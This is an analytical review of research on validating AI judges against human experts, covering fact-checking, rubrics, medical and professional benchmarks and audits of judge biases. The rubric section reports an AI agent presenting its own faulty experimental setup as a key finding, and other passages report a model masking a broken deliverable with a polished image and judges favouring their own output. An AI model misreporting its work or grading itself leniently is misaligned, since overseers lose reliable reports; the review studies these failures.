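Splitting claims into parts before checking them has had mixed results in tests. *CREDENCE* reports gains on all five of its benchmarks, from 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already simple to 25.8 points on complex scientific ones. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and reliable labels. Otherwise, it can have no effect or make results worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that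 the benefit also varies with the model doing the checking.

### Citations and research reports

AI research agents produce long reports with many citations. Checking a citation is simpler than an open search because the citation identifies the page to read. A judge's agreement with people depends on what it has to judge. For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini sorted citation problems into categories on five tasks, and its kappa with the majority view of three annotators ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. The annotators also agreed well with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and works for more than two raters, was at least 0.81.

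Agreement was lower on whether the sources supported every aspect of a claim. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and an AI judge agreed on 69% of claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher considered not fully supported. If the researchers were right, the judge was too lenient on about a quarter of all the claims. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%.

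This kind of leniency could inflate published scores. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compares 14 models on whether their links work, whether the linked pages are relevant and whether the pages support the claims. Support fell as the agents searched more, while the other two measures stayed about the same. A judge that was equally lenient throughout would make all the support scores too high, but the decline would remain.

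Human labels contain errors too. The checker in *DeepFact* (2026) disagreed with the labels in an existing benchmark on 36 of 200 claims. The researchers attributed 32 of these disagreements to ambiguous claims or doubtful labels. If the checker was right on all 32, its accuracy was 98% instead of 82%. But the researchers were assessing their own system, and they re-examined only the disagreements, so they would have missed any claims on which the checker and the label were both wrong.

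*DEER* (2025) avoids that problem by using a fresh sample. Two subject experts each checked 100 randomly chosen claims independently, then settled their differences by discussion. The procedure also has a separate category for pages the checker can't open, such as paywalled ones, so a claim doesn't count as false merely because its source is inaccessible.

### Contested political claims

Political fact-checking adds the problem of choosing which sources to trust. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The models performed well with a curated database of fact-checks, but web search and step-by-step reasoning were not enough to make them reliable.

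PolitiFact's published ratings served as the ground truth, so the test measures agreement with one organisation and can't show how often other fact-checkers would have agreed. The database also drew on PolitiFact's own articles, and with those in the prompt, the task becomes much like matching an answer to a reference. The result is encouraging for previously checked claims that are circulating again, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

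In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how AI models report the news, experts agreed only modestly on whether claims were supported, with an alpha of 0.39 on the test set (95% interval 0.26 to 0.51). If they had used the two labels equally often, two experts would have agreed about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

One disputed claim was that "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. The UN has 193 members, so "most" means at least 97. But two careful experts could read the same speeches and reach opposite verdicts, because they could disagree about whether a call to add permanent members amounts to saying that the Council lacks legitimacy, and whether to count governments that signed a joint statement but never raised the matter themselves.

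The researchers had senior experts settle the disagreements, then compared an AI judge's labels with the settled ones. The judge's macro F1, an accuracy score that gives both labels equal weight, was 0.69, where random guessing would get about 0.5 at best. It would be useful to compare this score with how closely a single expert matches the settled labels. It can't be compared with the alpha of 0.39, which measures how well experts agree with each other. A judge at 0.69 might be no worse than a typical expert and still be wrong too often to correct news reports unsupervised.

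Forum AI, which builds AI judges for political topics, tries to reduce such disagreement before any model is involved. According to its own account, *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, it interviews specialists in intelligence, journalism, academic research and foreign policy about how they assess an answer. Its staff turn the interviews into criteria, watch the experts apply them to real AI answers, and revise the criteria until the experts' verdicts are consistent. They then adjust AI judges to reproduce the experts' verdicts and reasoning. The hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel and to Forum AI's leadership.

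Forum AI writes that there is little published evidence that AI judges of political bias are valid, and its account gives no agreement figures. Even a high figure could mislead, because experts who have helped revise the criteria until they agree will agree on the cases they practised on. A fair test needs new answers and experts who took no part in the revision.

Revision can also make criteria easier to apply by removing what is hard to judge. For example, "weighs the sources fairly" might become "cites a source from each side". Experts and AI judges would agree more on the second version, but it would reward an answer that gives a rumour and an official investigation equal weight.

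Forum AI wants its judges to capture the central tendency of expert opinion. When experts split six to four on a claim, a single verdict leaves out the minority view. A judge could instead estimate the share of experts who would accept the claim, and researchers could check that estimate against a new panel of experts.

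## Agreement studies on expert work

Most professional work has no reference answer. Medical advice, a legal memo or an attempt to replicate a research paper can be right in some respects and wrong in others, and a grader has to weigh one against the other. Developers usually give an AI judge a rubric for this, then check its verdicts against those of experts.

### How a rubric works

A rubric replaces a broad question, such as whether a medical answer is good, with several narrow ones that a judge can answer yes or no. Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their two-year-old has swallowed some paracetamol tablets. A simple rubric for the reply might have three criteria:

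| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to contact a poison centre or emergency services at once | +6 |
| Asks how many tablets the child took, and when | +4 |
| Suggests making the child vomit | −5 |

The last criterion describes a mistake, so a reply that meets it loses points. The score is

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

A reply that meets only the first two criteria scores 10/10, or 100%. One that gives the emergency advice but asks no questions scores 60%. One that meets the first two criteria but also suggests vomiting scores (6 + 4 − 5)/10, or 50%.

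The rubric therefore ranks dangerous advice only slightly below a forgotten question. Whoever chose the weights may not have intended this, and another doctor might have deducted 20 points for the mistake. The weights also determine how much a judge's error changes the score. If the judge overlooks the suggestion about vomiting, the last reply's score doubles to 100%, even though the judge got the other two criteria right. An agreement rate that counts every criterion equally doesn't show how large this effect is.

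A rubric also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set the models' text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This work could pass a rubric that checked whether the experiment ran and whether the write-up stated its main result. Few people would think to add a check for that particular error in advance.

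### Medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses GPT-4.1 to grade chatbots' medical answers against rubrics. To validate the judge, OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on whether answers met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these data, which consist of 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer checked against one of 34 general criteria. Two to five physicians, usually only two, judged each case.

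The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could have arisen by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

HealthBench instead reports macro F1, which weights both labels equally, so a judge that marked everything as met would score less than 0.45. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, compares each physician with the others who judged the same case and reports a macro F1 of 0.672. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the project's own judge, scored 0.698 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705). Both models agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other.

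Gemma and GPT-4.1 give quite different final scores, even though they look almost interchangeable by this measure. On HealthBench answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Gemma's score was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. The two judges graded separate sets of answers, but *MeditronFO* gives a good reason to attribute the gap to the judge. Gemma's score for answers that the model wrote with little reasoning was higher than OpenAI's score for answers written with a lot of reasoning.

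Gemma was more lenient than the other judge on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations. The physicians' verdicts cover only the 34 general criteria, so the validation can't show which judge is closer to what physicians would say on the conversation-specific ones. A fixed correction wouldn't help, because the difference between the judges varies with the type of criterion. The project therefore compares models only when the same judge has graded them.

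Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why physicians disagree. Some physicians are stricter than others, but this accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is specific to the case or random. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. However, the analysis measured an answer's quality from the same verdicts, which partly guarantees that pattern.

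Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the patient's question more than doubled the odds that graders disagreed, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement by giving graders fuller cases, but only slightly, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

### Replicating research papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without access to the original code. Each paper has a rubric structured as a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This branches into broad parts and then into narrow requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes, such as that the code sorts a reward signal into 32 bins in a specified way. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these narrow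 requirements. The judge passes or fails each one, and a program then takes weighted averages of the results at each level, up to the top of the tree.

Grading one attempt takes an expert tens of hours. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, costs about $66 per attempt. For each requirement, it reads the paper and the files it ranks as most relevant from the attempt.

The researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and used those grades as the ground truth. The o3-mini judge's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. The o3-mini judge's score varied with the type of requirement, from 0.94 on whether the attempt's results matched the paper's to 0.82 on whether the code had run successfully and 0.72 on whether the code correctly implemented a method. Resolvers on prediction markets also did best when they only had to compare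 a published figure with the question.

Starace and colleagues treat the human grades as perfect, so readers can't tell how close 0.83 is to the agreement between two experts. They acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than an expert.

Hundreds of verdicts per paper should cancel out some of the judge's random errors, but a bias can remain. Suppose an attempt truly meets a share p of its requirements, all with equal weight, and the judge gets a share e of its verdicts wrong at random. The expected score is

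p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

The judge got about 17% of verdicts wrong in the validation test. At that rate, an attempt that meets 20% of the requirements would score about 30%, because it fails four times as many requirements as it meets, so more errors would raise its score than lower it.

The judge's errors can't follow this pattern on every attempt. If they did, no score would fall below 17%, but three of the six agents in the main experiment averaged less than 5%. Very poor work is easy to grade because an attempt without the required script automatically fails every requirement about running code or matching results. An accuracy figure from five papers therefore may not apply to attempts that are much better or worse than those tested.

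The researchers also tried a coarser rubric, in which the judge scored whole branches of the tree at once. In one attempt, this cut the cost to a tenth and made the grade only slightly less accurate, but the results were unsatisfactory in other cases. They expect stronger judges to need less detailed rubrics.

### Professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in fields including law, nursing and finance wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and results in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck.

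Expert graders chose between deliverables without being told who had made them, though they may sometimes have guessed, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour, and three experts graded each of the models' deliverables.

The researchers also built a judge from GPT-5 and tested it on 208 of the 220 tasks they had released, leaving out 12 that it couldn't grade reliably. Two graders received full credit for the same preference, half credit if only one of them called a tie, and none for opposite preferences. On this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the judge and experts and 70.8% between experts.

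Both rates were higher for weaker models, because their work is easier to tell from a professional's. If experts prefer the human's version 90% of the time, a judge that always picks the human will agree with them 90% of the time. This strategy would have done badly on Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, because experts preferred the human's work to Claude's only 52.4% of the time. An unchanged judge is therefore likely to agree with experts less often as the models it grades improve.

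The judge also agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's strongest models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers. They made the judge public as a cheaper option but still recommend human graders.

### Mathematical proofs

A solution to a math problem can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so checking the answer isn't enough. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents separate tests for answers and proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses in both.

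Gemini matched the human grade on 791 of 800 solutions, a kappa of about 0.98, when it only compared a final answer with the reference. To grade a proof, it also received a reference solution and detailed guidelines for awarding points. Human experts graded proofs from 0 to 7.

The proof judge's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' scores, according to *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a newer system for solving competition problems. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal, so a judge that gave every model ten points too many could still have a correlation of 1 with the experts. DeepMind also compared the scores across models, so errors on individual proofs could cancel out.

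The result is still impressive because Gemini 2.5 Pro earned only 17.6% of the points when it wrote its own proofs for the harder half of the problems. The reference solution presumably made up for much of this weakness, as reference answers did for the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested on finance questions. It should help less when a proof takes a different approach from the reference, since the judge then has to follow an argument it might not have been able to find.

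Luong and colleagues also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with human grades, for testing other judges. A judge must sort each proof into one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) or incorrect (0). The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Confusing "correct" with "almost correct" changes the score by only one point, but rating a "partial" proof as "almost correct" raises it by five.

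Each proof in the set has a single human grade, so users can't calculate how often two experts agree. DeepMind relied on human grading for its main results on proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* used the AI judge for most of its main results, but Olympiad medallists, problem writers and mathematicians graded one full run with each of two Gemini models. The paper warns that the judge can be less accurate on proofs written by AI.

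A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so no AI judge is needed. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

### Agreement between experts as a benchmark

The table compares each judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other, where the studies allow it:

| Source | Work and judge | Judge and expert | Two experts | Gap |
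|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical answers, GPT-4.1 | F1 0.709 | F1 0.672 | +0.037 |
| *MeditronFO* | Medical answers, Gemma 4 31B | F1 0.698 | F1 0.672 | +0.026 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional tasks, GPT-5 | 65.7% | 70.8% | −5.1 points |
| Starace and colleagues | Research replications, o3-mini | F1 0.83 | Treated as perfect | Unknown |
| Luong and colleagues | Proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correlation 0.93 | One grade per proof | Unknown |

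The highest figures in the table come from studies that can't report a gap. The AI judges of medical answers score much lower but compare well with physicians, because physicians agree with each other so little. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a similar result from another medical study, by Bedi and colleagues, in which a panel of language models reached a reliability of 0.47 and clinicians reached 0.43 among themselves, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

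The GDPval gap looks small, but it grows under the same majority-view reasoning that applied to Zheng and colleagues' chatbot votes. If each expert sides with the majority with probability a, and the judge does so with probability b, the reported rates give, ignoring ties,

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.708, so a ≈ 0.82

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.657, so b ≈ 0.74

The GPT-5 judge therefore disagrees with the majority on about 26% of comparisons, while a typical expert does so on 18%. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that every comparison is equally contested, which is surely false.

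By the same reasoning, the small leads of the medical judges don't show that they judge better than physicians.

Low agreement between experts can have several causes. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall, but only 48% on borderline cases of abnormal cells. Some of those readings were presumably wrong, and more careful review could reduce the errors. But if two physicians disagree about how much a chatbot should hedge, they may have different views of good communication, and more careful review won't produce a single correct verdict.

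The comparison also depends on which experts the researchers hire. Hurried or poorly qualified graders agree with each other less, so a judge tested against them can look as good as an expert when it isn't. Researchers could guard against this by having a second group of experts review the cases where the judge and the first group disagree, and a random sample of the cases where they agree.

### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

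Epoch AI ran a series of tests of AI models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and writing short articles. Its staff graded all the results by hand instead of using AI judges, with rubrics based on what they would expect of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two models are roughly tied on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

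Part of the difference may be chance. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and the two models' predecessors had tied at 65%. If the November round was about the same size and the difference between the models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, a 95% interval around the average difference would extend about 17 points either way.

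The difference may also be real, because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues note. In their October test, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Asked for a chart in Epoch's style, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean and simple one. Two models could easily tie on clearly defined work and differ on work that requires judgment.

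Even tests of professional work select for tasks that suit grading. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks. They found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that a high score wouldn't mean a model could do the whole job. The forecasting questions that Bosse and colleagues used were selected much more strictly for how well they suit grading.

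Epoch's own choice of tasks has the opposite effect. It dropped a basic charting task, which it has already partly automated, from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The finding that no model meets the standard therefore applies only to the remaining tasks.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI judge with the same preference would have overrated the models' work and might have concluded that the models had already reached the employee standard. This is a reason to trust the hand grading more, though Epoch's staff had a personal interest in whether AI could do their jobs.

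The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge built by the team behind the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects. The judge is an agent that opens the AI's work and the human's in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the client would accept the AI's version. The team calibrated it on earlier models but concluded that human judges were still necessary.

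One project shows how newer models can make grading harder. GPT-5.5 was asked for a bathroom design and supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge that looked only at the picture would have given the work far too much credit.

### Who writes the rubric?

People spent many tens of hours over several weeks producing the PaperBench rubric for each paper. Two research engineers drafted the rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors then checked and corrected it. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

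The researchers also tried having models write the rubrics instead of people. Models such as o1 were very good at explaining and summarising the papers, but struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to finish, even with carefully engineered prompts. Reviewing the models' drafts was also difficult, because a rubric can have more than a thousand entries. The researchers thought models might be more useful for critiquing rubrics that people had written. The trial was preliminary and used models from early 2025, so today's models may well do better.

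PaperBench acknowledges that many other rubrics for the same paper would be just as valid as the expert's, since whoever writes a rubric has to decide which results matter most. A model's rubric could therefore differ from the expert's without being worse.

Models may also interpret the same criterion differently. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models sort HealthBench's criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, where a normative criterion requires a value judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 91% of the criteria as normative, and Gemini 3 Pro classified 71%. Agreement among the three models, corrected for chance, was only about 0.43. If models differ on which criteria involve values, they will probably make different choices when they write their own criteria.

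Wording a rubric's criteria better may do little to make graders agree. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about normative criteria, but the wording and length of the criteria and the length of the answer together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. A rubric's author has more influence over which qualities earn points than over how often two experts agree about a borderline answer.

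A fair test of model-written rubrics would have experts and a model write separate rubrics for the same tasks, then have one judge grade the same work with both. Other experts, who hadn't seen either rubric, would rank the work by overall quality. The rubric whose scores came closer to their ranking would be the better one. Agreement on individual criteria would be a poor measure, because a model could raise it by writing trivial criteria such as "includes a summary".

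The test should also cover cases where one model does the work, writes the rubric and judges the result. When GPT-6 Astra treated its own faulty setup as a discovery, it evidently didn't detect the mistake. If it had also written the rubric, it probably wouldn't have included a criterion that caught the problem, and as the judge it might well have given itself credit for an interesting finding.

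## Audits and controlled experiments on judges

An agreement study usually tests one or two judges on one kind of work. An audit gives many judges the same tests, which can show whether a good result on one set of items carries over to another. A controlled experiment changes one feature of an item, such as its length, to see whether the verdict changes.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

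In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench, which grew out of the study by Zheng and colleagues, has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, with the answer that people preferred as the ground truth. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one answer labelled as better. All the tests were in English, and the researchers switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of most of the newer models.

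The table gives Cohen's kappa for seven of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
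| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. This is partly because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are close together. All 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and Llama leads MiniMax by only 0.035. With 2,391 comparisons, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.015 or more, so much of the MT-Bench order could be due to chance. On JudgeBench, the kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875, and MiniMax leads Llama by 0.43.

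Llama's fifth place therefore meant little to begin with. The benchmarks also measure different abilities. A judge can agree with people about which chatbot answers are better and still be unable to tell a correct proof from a faulty one. Someone who needs a judge for mathematics or code would learn almost nothing from a model's rank on MT-Bench.

### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. If both figures described the same items, the chance agreement C would have to be

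C = (A − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.85 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.71

Chance agreement that high requires very lopsided labels. Two raters would reach it if each gave the most common label about 82% of the time. But MT-Bench's labels are fairly balanced, and the researchers themselves put chance agreement at about one third.

The two figures apparently cover different sets of pairs, since the 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties and kappa seems to include them. Suppose people call a fifth of the pairs ties and the judge never does. If the judge matches people on 85% of the other pairs, it matches them on 68% of all pairs. If it also picks each answer half the time, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.47.

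Excluding ties can therefore explain almost all of the discrepancy. The original MT-Bench study fits this explanation, since GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties included corresponds to a kappa of 0.49. RewardBench, which has no tied labels, also fits. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.3% of its labels, which would give a kappa of 0.886 if the labels were evenly split, close to the reported 0.879.

Norman and colleagues call the drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48 "kappa deflation" and attribute its size to MT-Bench's balanced labels, but balanced labels lower chance agreement. On pairs with a clear winner, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, so correcting for chance accounts for about 15 points of the drop. Most of the rest comes from the judges' failure to recognise ties. That failure matters if a judge has to say when two pieces of work are equally good, but much less if it only has to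 rank two systems over many comparisons.

### Stable verdicts that depend on position

The audit also found judges that are reliable without being valid. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of the judges tested. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and changed its verdict on 12% and 22% of pairs, respectively. Only rerunning these judges on the same prompts would not have revealed that answer order affected their verdicts.

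Norman and colleagues also report a position bias of 0.192 for Qwen, meaning that the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from one half. This is hard to reconcile with the flip rate. When every pair appears in both orders and a judge flips on a share f of them, the first answer's share of wins can differ from one half by at most f/2, which is about 0.095 here. Tie verdicts may have distorted the count. The flip rate is the safer figure, and it supports the same conclusion.

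### Changing the judge

If a company upgrades its judge and its chatbot's scores go up, the chatbot may have improved, or the new judge may be more generous. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied this problem in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, on four collections of human-labelled work.

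In 18 comparisons between neighbouring model versions, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size gave a reliable gain, and only on two collections. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smallest Qwen3 to 61.7% with the next size. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

Later upgrades may still have an effect. Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar rose further, to 67.8% at the largest size, though each step was too small to pass the test on its own. On PandaLM, a broader collection, the largest Qwen3 was no better than the smallest. No judge was best on all four collections, which agrees with the changes in rank that Norman and colleagues found.

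An organisation can separate the two explanations by having both judges grade the same set of old answers. If the new judge scores those answers higher than the old judge does, at least part of the rise comes from the change of judge. The comparison has to cover each type of work, because an upgrade that improves grading on one type may not improve it on another.

### Noticing when a claim changes

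Most tests of bias check that a verdict stays the same when nothing important has changed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, also checked that it changes when it should. They measured two rates:

- S is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- R is the share of edits that alter the claim after which the verdict changes.

A judge that approves everything gets a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0, so a high S is no evidence of a high R.

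The researchers asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Suppose a trial suggests that a drug may reduce pain in adults under 40. A claim would go beyond that evidence if it replaced "adults under 40" with "adults", which widens its scope, or dropped "may", which makes it stronger.

One model wrote the edits, a model from another family checked them, and three people decided whether each edited claim said more than the original. The judges were models from neither family. They graded each claim on a scale, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its verdict unchanged on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

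On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered the claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the claim-altering edits, and Llama 4 Scout after 9.3%. The judges caught 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim, 26.2% of those that strengthened it, and 21.0% of those that deleted words such as "may". Such errors would matter in fact-checking, where a single qualifier can decide whether a claim is true.

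The seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so today's strongest ones may do better. R may also understate what the judges detected, because a judge could have lowered its grade without crossing the cut-off. According to the abstract, prompts for accuracy have opposite effects on the two kinds of edit, but according to the section on that experiment, nobody measured this.

Models that judge answers about images can overlook missing evidence, much like the resolver that rarely annulled questions. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers to questions about pictures, then replaced each picture with a black image. A careful judge should lower its score sharply, because it can no longer check the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 91% of the largest possible drop, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 19%. When they instead replaced the question with an unrelated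 one, GPT-5.1 gave the lowest possible score, so it could evidently recognise a contradiction.

### Cues that should not affect a verdict

Several biases lead a judge to prefer a worse answer because of a feature unrelated to quality. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to test 12 such features. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For features of the writing, they used a model to rewrite both answers so that the worse one had the feature and the better one lacked it. They then used another model to help discard pairs whose ranking the rewriting seemed to have reversed.

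The table shows the percentage of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong:

| Feature that favours the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears first | 52.8 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 25.4 |
| Is longer | 66.0 | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
| Cites an authority | 28.2 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Has attractive formatting | 41.1 | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
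| Sounds confident | 35.3 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Has claimed majority support | 43.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 22.6 |

The four models on the right are from 2025 and do much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but every feature still reversed some of their verdicts.

These rates can exaggerate the effect of the features, because judges' verdicts also change for other reasons. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 correct verdicts to wrong ones and only 118 wrong verdicts to correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. The filter, however, makes the rates understate the effect, because it kept pairs that a strong model could still rank correctly after the rewriting. The true effect on Claude probably lies between the 2.1-point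 drop in accuracy and the 10% of correct verdicts that it reversed.

### Position

In the audit by Norman and colleagues, swapping the two answers changed the average judge's verdict on 10% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. The best judges changed far fewer verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 3.8% on MT-Bench and 2.2% on JudgeBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 3.5% and 2.0%. In the July study by Yang and colleagues, MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar.

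Some of these changes are random. Two runs of Opus with the answers in the same order differed on at least 2% of MT-Bench pairs, so position can explain only part of its 3.8%. Repeated runs of Qwen 3 8B differed on at most 1%, so almost all of its 19% must come from the order.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and accept a winner only if the two verdicts match. This prevents position alone from deciding a pair, but it doubles the number of judgments, and the average judge would leave about a sixth of JudgeBench pairs undecided because its verdicts conflict. Choosing the order at random requires only one judgment per pair. Over many comparisons, it keeps position from favoring either system, although some individual verdicts will still be wrong.

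### Length

Recent evidence on length bias appears contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost none on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that the problem has shrunk considerably since 2023, when studies found that length and style accounted for 20–40% of the variance in verdicts. In JudgeBiasBench, however, the four newer models reversed 11–31% of their correct verdicts when given a longer wrong answer.

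These studies measure different things. A correlation is based on answers that differ in many ways besides length. If longer answers are often better, a good judge should often choose them, and a positive correlation would not be evidence of bias. JudgeBiasBench instead lengthens the worse answer. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless padding to answers, and their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The older figures are also shares of variance, which can't be compared directly with correlations. A share of 20% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45.

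A correlation near zero is surprising in any case. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that human voters chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of the usable MT-Bench comparisons. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time would have to choose the longer answer in at least 55% of them. If the correlation depended only on which answer was longer, it would then be at least 0.1. Very long answers could weaken a correlation based on word counts, and the two studies may have used somewhat different pairs, but neither seems likely to explain why all 21 judges were below 0.011.

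The small effect in the audit is therefore weak evidence that length no longer matters. Length bias has probably declined, since stronger models did better in both experiments that manipulated length. These experiments used different judges and texts than the older studies did, so they can't show how large the decline has been.

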